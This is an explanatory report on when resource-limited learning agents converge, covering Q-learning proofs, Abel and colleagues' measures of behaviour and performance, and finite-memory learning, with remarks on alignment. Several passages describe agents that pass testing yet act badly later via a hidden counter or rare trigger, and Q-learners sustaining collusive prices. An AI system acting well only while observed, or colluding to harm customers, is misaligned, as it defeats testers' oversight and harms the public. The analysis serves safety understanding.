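# Convergence of bounded agents: when resource-limited learners settle on a policy, and whether an aligned one stays aligned

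## What it means for a learning agent to converge

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning by trial and error. An agent is a program that repeatedly chooses an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment, and uses them to adjust its later choices. It converges when some feature of it stops changing, or changes by less and less, as it learns. The best-known convergence guarantees are for idealised learners with unlimited time and perfect arithmetic. A bounded agent, by contrast, has limited memory, computation or knowledge. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) points out that every agent anyone builds is bounded, since a finite computer can't memorise histories of arbitrary length or handle real numbers of infinite precision. The paper uses the term strictly, for an agent with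 finitely many internal configurations.

### A cleaning robot

A hypothetical cleaning robot can detect only whether its battery is full or low, and it can either clean or return to its charger. Cleaning on a full battery earns a reward of 1, and half the time the battery is low afterwards. Cleaning on a low battery earns 1 half the time, and the battery stays low. The other half of the time, the robot stalls, the reward is −3, and someone carries it to the charger, where the battery refills. Returning to the charger earns 0 and always leaves the battery full.

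The environment is whatever determines the robot's observations and rewards, which here means the battery, the floor and the charger. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can distinguish, such as "clean when full, dock when low". To compare policies over a long future, designers choose a discount factor, a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one.

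The robot's world is a Markov decision process (MDP), meaning that the next observation and reward depend only on the current observation and action. This is a substantial assumption. It would fail if old batteries drained faster than new ones, because what happens next would then depend on the battery's age as well as its charge, and the robot cannot observe the age.

### Q-learning and its guarantee

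Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his doctoral thesis of 1989. The algorithm keeps one number, Q(s, a), for each situation s and action a. The number is an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\,\bigr]$$

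Here r is the reward received, s′ is the situation that followed, and α is the step size, the weight given to new evidence relative to the old estimate. Suppose every entry starts at 0 and α is ½. The robot cleans on a full battery, receives a reward of 1 and finds its battery low, so the entry for cleaning when full rises to 0.5. It then docks, which brings no reward but leads to a full battery, whose best entry is now 0.5. The entry for docking when low therefore rises to ½ × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Repeated updates thus credit actions for the later rewards they make possible.

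The correct values in this example are 6.90 for cleaning and 6.21 for docking when the battery is full, and 4.90 for cleaning and 6.21 for docking when it is low. The best policy is therefore to clean when full and dock when low. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates reach such correct values in the limit, with probability one, in any MDP with finitely many situations and actions and with bounded rewards. The agent must store its estimates in a table with a separate entry for each pair of situation and action, and must try every pair infinitely often. The step sizes have to shrink at the right rate. If αᵢ(s, a) is the step size at the i-th trial of action a in situation s, then for every pair

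$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\alpha_i(s,a)=\infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\alpha_i(s,a)^2<\infty .$$

This works even though the agent corrects its estimates with other estimates that may be just as wrong. Suppose the worst entry in the table is off by d. The quantity in square brackets is then off by at most γd on average, because the reward is right on average and the discount factor shrinks any error in the value of the next situation. So, on average, each correction pulls an entry towards a target that is less wrong than the worst entry. Individual targets are still noisy, but the shrinking step sizes average out the noise. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the modern proof in these terms. Watkins and Dayan instead imagined writing each trial on a card. They showed that the agent's current estimates are exactly the correct values for an artificial game in which a player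 replays the cards from the top of the deck downwards. As the deck grows, the game comes to resemble the real environment.

The convergence of Q-learning is unusually well established. Convergence proofs are easy to get wrong, and *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) lists several peer-reviewed ones later found to contain serious errors. Zhang therefore proved the Q-learning result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof assumes that the agent chooses its actions by one fixed policy throughout, so the agent never acts on what it learns. Zhang expects that extending the proof to an agent whose behaviour changes with its estimates would need major changes to the framework.

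### What the conditions require of a real machine

The most obvious difficulty is the size of the table. The robot needs only four entries, but if it had a camera that produced ten-by-ten images in black and white, it would need entries for 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, about 10³⁰. Practical systems replace the table with a formula that has far fewer adjustable numbers, and Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may not converge correctly with such a formula.

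Trying everything infinitely often is a strange requirement for a working machine. The robot would have to keep cleaning with a low battery, and so keep stalling in the corridor, for as long as it runs. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a robot in a dangerous environment, which has to explore throughout its existence and will sometimes be harmed as a result. The condition also can't be met if the agent can make irreversible mistakes, unless somebody can put it back where it was. Watkins and Dayan do not require one unbroken run, so a simulator that can be reset would be enough, but a machine outside a simulator often can't be reset. Watkins and Dayan add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under weaker conditions.

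The first of the two sums already implies the requirement. As *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) makes explicit, the sum includes only the times the agent tries the pair, and finitely many step sizes cannot add up to infinity. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) adds the extreme case of a pair that the agent can never reach, for which the sum is empty and the condition fails.

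The first sum ensures that the corrections are large enough in total to erase any starting error. Step sizes of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on would fail because the starting guess would permanently keep about 29 per cent of its weight. The second sum makes the effect of luck in single trials die away. Step sizes of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on satisfy both conditions. A fixed step size violates the second. At α = 0.1, the next trial would move the entry for cleaning on a low battery by 0.17, up or down, even if the entry were exactly correct. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024) shows that the estimates then keep oscillating around a mean that is itself wrong by an amount roughly proportional to the step size, so averaging them over time does not remove the error.

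To keep shrinking its step size, an agent needs a counter that can grow without limit. Zhang notes that practitioners rarely keep a separate counter for each entry, and his theorem does without them, but it still uses step sizes that shrink with the total number of steps. A machine with fixed memory will eventually run out of room for either kind of counter. Abel and colleagues leave open whether a Q-learner with finitely many internal configurations can converge in the sense of the 1992 theorem.

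### Policy, performance and beliefs

In Watkins and Dayan's theorem, a table of estimates converges. Estimates are a kind of belief, and an agent's beliefs can settle while its behaviour keeps changing. Convergence can mean at least three things. An agent's policy has converged when, after some time, the probabilities of its actions in each situation no longer change. Its performance has converged when its expected reward, whether a discounted sum or an average per step, no longer changes. Its beliefs have converged when its estimates, or the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses about the world, no longer change. Abel and colleagues define convergence for behaviour and performance, and set aside convergence in an agent's uncertainty about the world.

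The simplest case of a mismatch is a tie. If the robot has two equally good chargers, both entries approach 6.21, but small corrections may keep reversing which is higher. A robot that always picks the higher entry may then switch between chargers forever without losing reward. This is possible because, as Watkins and Dayan note, the correct values are unique although there may be several optimal policies.

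A policy can also settle before the value estimates do. With a single charger, the smallest gap between the better and the worse action in the robot's table is 0.69. Once every entry is within 0.34 of its correct value, the order of the actions can no longer change, so a robot that always takes the higher-valued action has a settled policy. If the battery then wears out, the robot may keep behaving exactly as before while its reward falls.

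*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the convergence of the estimates to show that the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest entry, becomes optimal in the limit. But a learner that must try everything infinitely often cannot always be greedy. A common compromise is to act greedily most of the time and pick an action at random with a small probability ε (epsilon). If ε stays at 0.1, the robot's policy settles on one slightly worse than the best. Even with a perfect table, the robot still cleans on a low battery one time in twenty, because half of its random picks are wrong.

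Singh and colleagues showed that an agent can avoid this if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of visits to the situation. The random picks become rarer, but their probabilities still add up to infinity, so the agent never entirely stops trying each action, and its policy approaches an optimal one. According to them, the agent also becomes slower to adapt. A designer probably cannot have both full adaptability and optimal behavior, because the persistent exploration that keeps an agent adaptable also prevents it from acting optimally.

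### Convergence without a date

A guarantee that holds in the limit does not constrain an agent's behaviour during the first million steps, and convergence can be very slow even for a simple agent. An agent with one situation, one action and a reward that is always 0 has a single table entry, whose correct value is 0. If the entry starts at 1, its value at any time is also its error. Each trial multiplies the entry by 1 − α(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and step sizes α of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the entry is still about 0.52 after a thousand trials and about 0.26 after a million. With γ = 0.99, it is about 0.87 after a million. Halving the error takes roughly a thousand trials in the first case and 10³⁰ in the second, although both agents meet every condition of the theorem.

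*Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) showed how convergence time depends on the step size in general. With a step size of 1/t at time t, convergence time can grow exponentially in 1/(1 − γ), and a simple example in the paper shows that this is inherent in the choice of step size. With a step size of 1/t^ω, where ω is between ½ and 1, the growth is only polynomial. In the example above, where γ = 0.9, raising the step sizes to the power ¾ brings the entry down to about 0.16 after a thousand trials and about 0.000005 after a million. *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (2020) also traces the slowness of the 1/n rule to 1 − γ, and notes that discount factors close to 1 are typical in applications. So a proof of eventual convergence alone gives an engineer no reason to think that a particular machine has converged by the time it goes into service.

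### Bounds, and why alignment comes into it

Each way an agent can be bounded challenges some part of this account. An agent with little memory cannot retain its history or its counters. One that stores its estimates in a formula instead of a table can represent only some of the possible value functions, and perhaps not the correct one. If an agent reasons from a set of hypotheses about how its observations arise, the true one may not be among them. Limited computation can keep an agent from finding the best action even when it has enough information to identify it. An agent may also know too little about other agents, whose predictions or learning make the environment change in response to its behaviour, so a single fixed MDP no longer describes that environment. If an agent can modify itself, its learning rule may also change.

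An aligned agent is one that acts well by the goals its designers or users intended. The reward is an attempt to express those goals as numbers, and Watkins and Dayan's theorem concerns only the reward. If one of the robot's two chargers stands in front of a fire door and nobody included this in the reward, the robot's performance may converge perfectly while its behavior still alternates between harmless and dangerous. So it matters a good deal for alignment whether the policy has converged or only the score.

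Convergence seems relevant to alignment because people test an agent for a limited time and then rely on it for much longer. If its policy is still changing, the agent may later behave differently than it did during testing. Once its policy has settled, it will respond to the same situations with the same probabilities as before, so the earlier test results might still apply.

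## Convergence of an agent with finitely many states

In an MDP, a policy has settled when the agent's action probabilities for each situation stop changing. Outside an MDP, it may be impossible to list these situations, because the environment's response can depend on the whole history, and usually neither the agent nor its designer can see the environment's internal state. Abel and colleagues therefore define convergence in terms of the agent's own internal configurations, of which a real machine has only finitely many.

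### The agent as a finite machine

The bounded agent consists of a finite set S of agent states, a start state s₀, a policy π that gives the probability of each action in each agent state, and an update function u. If the agent is in state s, takes action a and receives observation o, its next state is u(s, a, o). An agent state is a complete internal configuration, including weights, memory, counters and anything else that affects what the agent does next.

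A cleaning robot that has finished learning may need only two agent states, "full" and "low". Its policy is to clean in "full" and dock in "low", and its update function sets the state to the latest battery reading. A robot that is still learning needs many more. Suppose it runs Q-learning with a fixed step size, stores each of its four table entries in 16 bits and remembers the last battery reading. Its agent state then takes 65 bits, so the robot has 2⁶⁵ (about 3.7 × 10¹⁹) agent states. The update function applies the Q-learning correction and rounds the result to 16 bits.

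Although this robot learns, its policy π is always the same rule, something like "look up the entries for the current battery reading and usually take the higher one". The entries are part of the agent state, so all the learning happens in the update function. The same is true of any bounded agent, so convergence has to depend on whether the agent still uses its ability to change, rather than on whether π has stopped changing.

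The definition requires updates to be deterministic but allows random actions. Abel and colleagues point out that it covers every agent built so far that has no access to random bits. Their examples are DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari games, and MuZero, which also mastered chess and Go. The definition also covers agents that use a pseudo-random number generator, because the seed is part of the agent state.

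Writers on alignment often use "bounded agent" more loosely. The entry *bounded agent* on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, describes an agent with realistic computing power and storage, noisy sensors and imperfect knowledge, which has to act while time passes in the outside world. Abel and colleagues require only that the agent have finitely many states, so an agent that took a thousand years to compute each update would still be bounded in their sense.

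### Minimal size and its limit

Their measure of behaviour is the minimal size from time t, the smallest number of agent states that would be enough to reproduce whatever the agent may still do from then on. Write λ for the agent, e for the environment, and λ(h) for the agent's action probabilities after history h. Then

$$c_t(\lambda,e)=\min\bigl\{n:\ \forall h\ \exists \lambda_n\ \forall h'\quad \lambda(hh')=\lambda_n(hh')\bigr\}$$

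where h ranges over the histories of length t or more that can occur with non-zero probability, λₙ over the agents with n states, and h′ over the continuations of h that can occur.

Suppose the learning robot also has a counter and stops updating its table after a million steps. Until then, a replacement must be able to learn as the robot does, which may take an enormous number of states. After that, a replacement needs only two states, one for each battery reading. The right two-state agent depends on the table the robot ended up with, which depends on chance. The formula allows for this because the replacement λₙ may differ from one history h to another.

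The limiting size, c∞, is the value that c_t approaches as t grows. It exists for every bounded agent in every environment. The histories of length t + 1 or more are a subset of those of length t or more, so a number of states that suffices at time t also suffices at t + 1, and the minimal size c_t never rises. The agent can serve as its own replacement, so c_t is at most the agent's actual number of states. Since c_t is a whole number and never less than one, it can fall only finitely many times, so after some time it stays constant.

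Abel and colleagues say that an agent's behaviour has converged when its minimal size can no longer decrease. Every bounded agent converges by this standard, so the informative questions are when it converges and to what size. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. If an agent waits for a signal that the environment sends at step one trillion, its minimal size may stay the same until then and drop afterwards.

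In familiar settings the limiting size has a natural interpretation. In a bandit problem the agent chooses among a set of actions in a single unchanging situation, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. If from some time on the agent uses the same action probabilities after every possible history, its limiting size is 1. If an agent in an MDP eventually follows one memoryless policy, meaning one that depends only on the latest observation, its limiting size is at most the number of possible observations, which is 2 for the cleaning robot. More generally, a policy that depends on the last k observations needs at most |O|ᵏ states, where |O| is the number of possible observations, so a robot that acts on its last three battery readings needs at most eight.

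The converses of these results do not hold. A robot that alternates between cleaning and docking, whatever its battery level, also has a limiting size of 2, but its policy is not memoryless because it sometimes cleans and sometimes docks on a full battery. In a bandit problem, a gambler who tries two machines ten times each and then stays with the one that paid more has a limiting size of 1. The result for bandits does not apply to this gambler, because it assumes the same final choice after every history, and the gambler's final choice depends on luck.

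That assumption also excludes much of ordinary Q-learning. Abel and colleagues concede that in many random environments there is probably no fixed time after which a Q-learner follows one memoryless policy in every history. The cleaning robot's policy settles once its table is accurate enough, but no deadline for this can be guaranteed. However long the robot has been learning, there is always some probability that a long enough run of luck will reverse the order of two entries.

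### Distortion and its limit

The corresponding measure for performance can't simply require that expected reward be constant. Even under the best policy, the robot expects more reward on a full battery than on a low one, and nobody would conclude from this that its performance had failed to converge. Abel and colleagues therefore compare performance only between two visits to the same agent state. Writing v(λ, e | h) for the agent's expected performance after history h, they define the distortion from time t as

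$$\delta_t(\lambda,e)=\sup_{(h,h')}\bigl|\,v(\lambda,e\mid h)-v(\lambda,e\mid hh')\,\bigr|$$

The pairs (h, h′) are those in which h has length t or more, the longer history hh′ can occur, and the agent state is the same after h as after hh′. The supremum is the largest gap over these pairs, or the value the gaps approach if there is no largest one. The performance v can be any bounded statistic of future rewards.

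There are always visits to compare, because an agent with n states must repeat one of them within any n + 1 consecutive steps. As t grows, fewer pairs of visits remain in the comparison, so the distortion never rises. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. The limiting distortion δ∞ therefore exists for every bounded agent in every environment.

The distortion, unlike the minimal size, can take any value in a continuous range, so it may approach its limit without ever reaching it. Abel and colleagues only suspect that this can happen, but a simple example shows that it can. If an agent has one state, its environment gives a reward of 1/t at step t, and performance is the next reward, then the distortion from time t is 1/(t + 1), which approaches 0 but is never 0.

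In an MDP, an agent has zero distortion from the start if its agent state always records the latest observation. When such an agent returns to an earlier agent state, the environment is also back in the same situation, so everything that can follow has the same probability as before. The learning robot with 2⁶⁵ agent states is such an agent, so its distortion is zero at the first step, when its table is still empty, and stays zero while it learns. Its reward may still rise for years, because each improvement takes it to a new agent state and distortion is measured only when the agent returns to an old one. Zero distortion therefore does not imply that the learning curve has leveled off, which is what engineers usually mean when they say performance has converged.

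### When the agent cannot tell where it is

Abel and colleagues also show that a Q-learner in an MDP can have a limiting distortion greater than zero. Their environment has two situations, o₁ and o₂, and two actions. "Move" takes the agent to the other situation and "stay" leaves it where it is. Either action earns −1 in o₁ and +1 in o₂. The discount factor is 0, so performance is the expected next reward. The agent's table has one entry for moving and one for staying, whichever situation the agent is in. The agent state consists of these entries, the step size and the rate of exploration.

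If the agent can be in the same agent state in both places, its next reward is −1 on one visit and +1 on another, and the distortion is 2. (The paper's proof reverses the two signs here, which doesn't change the gap.) Abel and colleagues argue that the agent state can be the same because the rewards need not change it, but whether this is true depends on the step size.

Suppose the step size stays at 0.1, both entries start at 0 and the agent starts in o₁. The agent can leave either place only by moving, which earns −1 from o₁ and +1 from o₂, so the corrections to the entry for moving alternate between negative and positive. These corrections make the entry negative whenever the agent is in o₂ and never negative in o₁. After many moves, the entry alternates between about −0.05 and +0.05. The table therefore indicates where the agent is, so the agent state is never the same in both places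 and the distortion is 0.

The example does work if the step size runs through a finite list of values that ends in 0. The table then stops changing, but the agent continues to explore at random and moves between o₁ and o₂ while staying in a single agent state, so the distortion is 2 from then on. Abel and colleagues claim only that some such learner exists, so their result stands, but it depends on a learner that no longer learns.

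### A settled policy with unsettled performance

The paper's account of this frozen learner contradicts another of its claims. The learner's action probabilities no longer change and do not depend on the situation, so it follows a memoryless policy in an MDP. But Abel and colleagues also state that any agent that settles on a memoryless policy in an MDP has a limiting distortion of 0. They suggest that this agreement between behaviour and performance may be why researchers have seldom had to distinguish the two.

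The problem also appears in a smaller example. An MDP alternates between two situations whatever the agent does, and gives a reward of 1 in one and 0 in the other. The agent has a single state and always takes the same action, so its policy is settled from the first step. The discount factor is 0, so performance is the next reward, which alternates between 1 and 0. Because the agent has only one state, every step is a return visit. The distortion is therefore always 1, and so is its limit. This counterexample is original to this report, not a published result, but it is short enough to check by hand.

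It also does not depend on a discount factor of 0. A cleaning robot that has one agent state and always cleans, even on a low battery, has a settled policy in its usual MDP. At γ = 0.9, its expected discounted reward is exactly 1 on a full battery and −1 on a low one, so its limiting distortion is 2.

The published proof relies on the correct premise that an agent with a settled policy acts the same way on both visits to an agent state. But its conclusion that the agent must also perform equally well on both does not follow, because the environment may be in a different situation the second time. A bandit problem has only one situation, so the corresponding claim for bandits is unaffected.

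The claim holds for MDPs under an extra assumption. One option is to require that the agent state record the last observation. The distortion is then zero by the result for such agents, whether or not the policy has settled. Another is to measure performance by average reward per step. The alternating environment gives an average of ½ from either situation, and the robot that always cleans averages 0 from either battery level, so the distortion is zero in both cases. However, average reward is enough only if the long-run average is the same from every starting point. It fails if the agent can stay at a fork arbitrarily long before chance sends it permanently into a region where the reward is 1 per step or one where it is 0. At the fork the expected average is between 0 and 1, and afterwards it is either 0 or 1.

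### Behaviour and performance can converge at different times

Abel and colleagues give two examples to show that, in general environments, an agent's behaviour and performance need not converge at the same time. Behaviour converges first in one example and performance converges first in the other, although the paper's appendix labels them the wrong way round.

Behaviour can converge before performance. An example is an agent that has one state and always takes the same action, in an environment where the reward is 0 until step 10 and 1 from then on. Performance is again the next reward. The minimal size is 1 from the start. The distortion is 1 at first, because the agent receives both rewards in the same state, and it falls to 0 when the reward changes.

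In the example of the opposite order, the reward is always 0, so the distortion is also 0. The agent alternates between two actions for ten steps and then repeats one of them forever. Abel and colleagues say that this agent needs two states at the start and one from step 10 on. Two are enough only if the environment signals step 10, for instance by sending a new observation. Without a signal, the agent has to count steps, and if it settles on the action it began with, it needs eleven states, one for each of the first ten steps and one for all later steps. In either version, performance converges at step 0 and behaviour at step 10.

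A tester who watches only the score would therefore see a change when the environment starts giving rewards, even though the agent acts as before, but would see no change when the agent stops using one of its two actions.

### Agents that count as converged too early

Suppose an agent acts well for N − 1 steps and badly on the Nth, and repeats this forever. If its observations carry no information about the time, it needs a counter with N values. Each value is a different number of steps from the next bad action, so no two can share an agent state, and the minimal size is N from the first step onwards. If the environment does not change over time, the distortion is 0, because each counter value always has the same future. The agent therefore counts as converged from the start in both behaviour and performance.

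The definitions are not really mistaken, since in every agent state the agent will always do what it did before. But the agent state includes the counter, which a tester may not be able to see. Anyone who starts the agent afresh and watches it for N − 1 steps will find no fault. A test of N consecutive steps would reveal the bad action, but the tester doesn't know N, and a counter of only 30 bits allows N to exceed a billion. Earlier test results apply to a converged agent when the tests covered the agent states that occur later, which is a much stronger condition than having covered the same observations.

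An agent can also count as converged before it has finished learning. Imagine a robot that cleans regardless of its battery reading until it first stalls, then learns to always dock when its battery is low. If its observations include its rewards, it needs three agent states: "never stalled", "cautious with a full battery" and "cautious with a low battery". After the stall, it needs only the two cautious states. Each attempt to clean on a low battery leads to a stall half the time, so the robot will eventually stall with probability one. Starting from a full battery, the chance that it has not stalled after a hundred steps is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

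But at every time t there is still a possible history in which the robot has never stalled. The minimal size has to cover all possible histories, so it stays at 3 forever. According to the definition, the robot's behaviour has converged at step 0, although its policy is practically certain to change soon and then never change back. The minimal size would also stay constant if the stall were instead a rare signal that makes a well-behaved agent behave badly.

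Abel and colleagues note that they chose to require convergence uniformly over all possible histories, and that other formulations are possible. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) lists several variants of a closely related notion, an agent that eventually stops switching between policies. One can require the agent to do this with probability one or only with high probability, and to match a final policy exactly or only approximately. If we follow the cautious robot along its actual history instead of taking the worst case over all histories, its minimal size falls from 3 to 2 at the moment of the stall, which seems right.

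### The environment is part of the result

The same list includes a choice between all histories and only those that can occur when a given agent interacts with a given environment. The definitions of limiting size and limiting distortion use only the histories that can occur. Suppose two robots behave identically until a fire alarm sounds, when one clears the corridor and the other blocks it. In a building without an alarm, they have the same minimal size and the same distortion at all times. A two-state robot that doesn't respond to alarms would reproduce the behaviour of both there. A robot that has converged in the training environment may therefore do something new when it first hears an alarm in a different building.

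The environment also affects how much memory the agent needs. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some earlier observation occurred, as a folded page corner shows a reader where she stopped. They prove that a history containing an artifact can be shortened by at least one observation without losing any information about the next observation. They also trained Q-learners to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Those that could see the shortest path marked on the floor collected more total reward with 16 adjustable weights per action than those without a visible path did with 64.

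Martin and colleagues measure the number of weights an agent needs to learn a task well, not its limiting size, but the environment can reduce limiting size in a similar way. If the agent that misbehaves on every Nth step is in a room with a clock that shows the position in the cycle, it no longer has to count. Its limiting size then drops from N to 2, with one state for acting well and one for acting badly. A small limiting size is therefore no evidence that an agent's behaviour is simple, and reducing the agent's internal memory would not necessarily remove the bad action.

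### What finiteness alone guarantees

An agent with finitely many states cannot keep entering new ones. If its environment also has finitely many states, this guarantees more than is apparent from these definitions. Each joint state of the system pairs an agent state with an environment state. The current joint state fixes the probabilities of the next one, so the system is a finite Markov chain, a process that moves at random among finitely many states and whose next step depends only on its current state.

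Every finite Markov chain eventually enters a recurrent class with probability one. A recurrent class is a set of states that can all be reached from one another and that the chain cannot leave. If the chain has m states, it has a positive probability of reaching such a class within m steps from any starting state. Let p be the smallest of these probabilities. The probability that the chain is still outside every recurrent class after km steps is then at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. Once inside, the chain keeps returning to every state in the class, and the share of time it spends in each approaches a fixed value, so the robot's average reward also settles.

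The argument fails if the environment can keep changing forever, for example because a battery wears out a little more with every cycle and never recovers. Abel and colleagues allow the environment to depend on the entire history, so their theorems apply in cases where the Markov chain argument does not.

Even within a recurrent class, the policy need not settle. Suppose the learning robot has a fixed step size of 0.1, never stops exploring, and currently has a correct table, with entries on a low battery of 4.90 for cleaning and 6.21 for docking. Fifteen successes in a row when cleaning on a low battery would raise the entry for cleaning above the entry for docking, if the other entries stay where they are. The odds against such a run are about 33,000 to 1, but because the robot keeps exploring, similar runs will occur infinitely often. Each time, the robot will prefer cleaning on a low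 battery until enough stalls have corrected the table. The long-run frequency of this mistake does settle.

A chain can also take a very long time to enter a recurrent class, even if it has few states. Suppose a chain must advance 100 times in a row to reach its only recurrent class, and at each step it either advances or returns to the start with equal probability. It has only 101 states, but the expected time to reach the recurrent class is about 2.5 × 10³⁰ steps.

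Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, found a similar problem in pairs of Q-learning programs that play games of competition, such as a market in which two firms set prices and the cheaper one gets all the customers. Because computers have finite precision, they restricted the table entries to a finite grid, which makes the learning process a finite Markov chain. They proved that without exploration, every recurrent class is a single state in which both programs charge the same price forever. That price can be any available one, including a high one that harms customers. If the programs explore with a small constant probability, the chain has one long-run distribution. As that probability approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the competitive outcome, in which both programs charge the lowest price.

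The reason is that one exploratory action can be enough to dislodge the programs from any high price, while it takes at least two to dislodge them from the competitive state. But the programs may take extremely long to reach that state, and Xu and Zhao report that the time grows faster than exponentially with the discount factor. Exploring unprofitable low prices keeps inflating the table entries for those prices, because each correction adds the discounted value of the best entry. When a program later relies on such an entry, the price earns less than the entry predicted, and both programs may return to higher prices. In Xu and Zhao's simulations, the pair resembled a random walk that almost always drifts away from its destination, and the expected time for such a walk to arrive is exponential in the distance. So high prices can last throughout any realistic run, even though they are certain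 to collapse eventually.

For large neural networks, counting the possible states gives no useful bound on when a state must repeat. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible configurations, a number with about 4.8 billion digits, and finiteness guarantees only that it will repeat a configuration within that many steps. Even six such weights provide 96 bits, and a 96-bit counter that advanced a billion times a second since the Big Bang would not yet have repeated a value. The network may repeat a configuration much sooner, for instance if its updates become so small that rounding removes them, but this would be due to the learning rule rather than finiteness.

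## Limited memory: settling, being right and continuing to learn

An agent with finitely many states, in an environment with finitely many states, eventually keeps returning to the same configurations, but it doesn't necessarily end up doing the right thing. The limits of a small memory are easiest to see in a problem without rewards. Somebody picks one of two coins at random, one that lands heads with probability 0.6 and one that lands heads with probability 0.4, and tosses it forever. After every toss, a machine has to guess which coin it is.

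A machine that could count without limit could tell whether a coin's probability of heads is 0.6 or 0.4, because the share of heads approaches the true value. But a machine with finitely many states cannot keep such a count.

### The smallest possible error

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found the lowest long-run error that a machine with m states can achieve. Its next state depends only on its current state and the latest toss, possibly with some added randomness, and each state has a fixed answer attached to it. The rules never change over time. Let w₀ and w₁ be the prior probabilities of the two coins. Let R be the largest factor by which one observation can favour the first coin over the second, multiplied by the largest factor by which one can favour the second over the first. The lowest error is then

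$$P^*=\frac{2\sqrt{w_0\,w_1\,R^{\,m-1}}-1}{R^{\,m-1}-1}$$

Heads is 1.5 times as likely with one coin and tails is 1.5 times as likely with the other, so R is 2.25. With equal priors the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + 1.5ᵐ⁻¹), which gives an error of 0.40 for two states, 0.229 for four and 0.025 for ten. A two-state machine reaches its limit by remembering only the last toss.

The formula holds only if R^(m−1) is at least as large as the prior odds. Otherwise the machine can do no better than ignore the tosses and always name the likelier coin, so an agent with very little memory may do best by never learning. If one coin starts out nine times as likely as the other, two or three states don't help, and a fourth reduces the error only from 0.1 to 0.0986.

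Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023) set out the proof in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*. For each state, they divide the share of time the machine spends there with one coin by the share with the other, then order the states by this ratio. In the long run, the machine must cross the line between any two neighbours equally often in both directions. Swapping the coins changes the relative frequency of the two crossings by a factor of at most R, so the ratio can grow by a factor of at most R from one state to the next. Across four states, it can grow by a factor of at most 2.25³, or about 11.4. If the machine is equally reliable with both coins, its odds of being right are at most the square root of this, 3.375 to 1, which means an error of at least 0.229.

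A plain counter does worse. Suppose a four-state machine moves up one state on heads and down one on tails, and stays put if it is already at the end. Its answer is the 0.6 coin when it is in either of the upper two states. If the coin does have a 0.6 chance of heads, the times the machine spends in the four states, from lowest to highest, are in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2.25 : 3.375. It is in one of the lower two states, and so wrong, 30.8% of the time.

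The machine's error is higher because it spends time in the middle states. It is 3.375 times as likely to be in the right end state as in the wrong one, but only 1.5 times as likely to be in the right middle state as in the wrong one. Hellman and Cover reduce the error by making the machine leave the end states rarely. If it ignores 99 out of 100 tosses that would normally move it out of an end state, it spends nearly all its time at the ends and its error falls to 0.230.

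The memory needed is small in absolute terms. Thirty-six states, less than six bits, are enough to bring the error below one in a million. Even if the coins had probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, about 1,150 states would bring it down to one per cent. But with a fixed number of states the error is never zero, unless some observation can rule out one of the hypotheses. If one coin had two heads, a single tail would rule it out, and a two-state machine could safely stop changing its answer after the first tail.

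### Locking in or changing forever

The four-state machine's error gets closer to 0.229 the more rarely it leaves its end states, but never reaches it. Hellman and Cover note that in general no machine is optimal, because there is always a slightly better one. If the four-state machine never leaves an end state, however, it stays in whichever one it reaches first. When it starts in a middle state, it ends up in the wrong one with an average probability of 7/19, or 0.368, so its error is no longer close to 0.229.

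A machine that locks in can do somewhat better than this, but not much. According to Berg and colleagues, Hellman and Cover also proved that a machine with states it can leave and never return to does no better than the best machine with one state fewer. With four states, such a machine therefore errs at least 30.8% of the time.

So the machine either settles permanently on an answer that may be wrong, or never stops changing its answer. If it ignores 99 out of 100 tosses when it is at either end, it takes about 1,200 tosses on average to get from the right end to the wrong one, and about 350 to get back. If it ignored 999 out of 1,000, both trips would take roughly ten times as long and the error would stay almost the same. Someone watching it for a few hundred tosses could easily conclude that it had settled.

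This matters if the machine is learning what people want. Suppose the tosses are signals from a robot's users about which of two things they want it to do, and each signal is right 60 per cent of the time. If every robot locks in as described, about 37 per cent of them end up doing the wrong thing permanently, but testing each robot once after it locks in identifies them, and the results stay valid. If the robots keep learning instead, each is wrong only about 23 per cent of the time, but a robot that passes a test may be wrong a thousand signals later.

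The limit stays the same even if the coin changes between tosses. In *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026) let an adversary choose the probability of heads before each toss, knowing every state the machine has been in. If the adversary may pick any probability between 0.6 and 0.7 under one hypothesis, and between 0.3 and 0.4 under the other, their theorem gives the same limit as for fixed coins with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, which is 0.229 for four states. In more general cases, their upper and lower limits differ by the value of at most one extra state.

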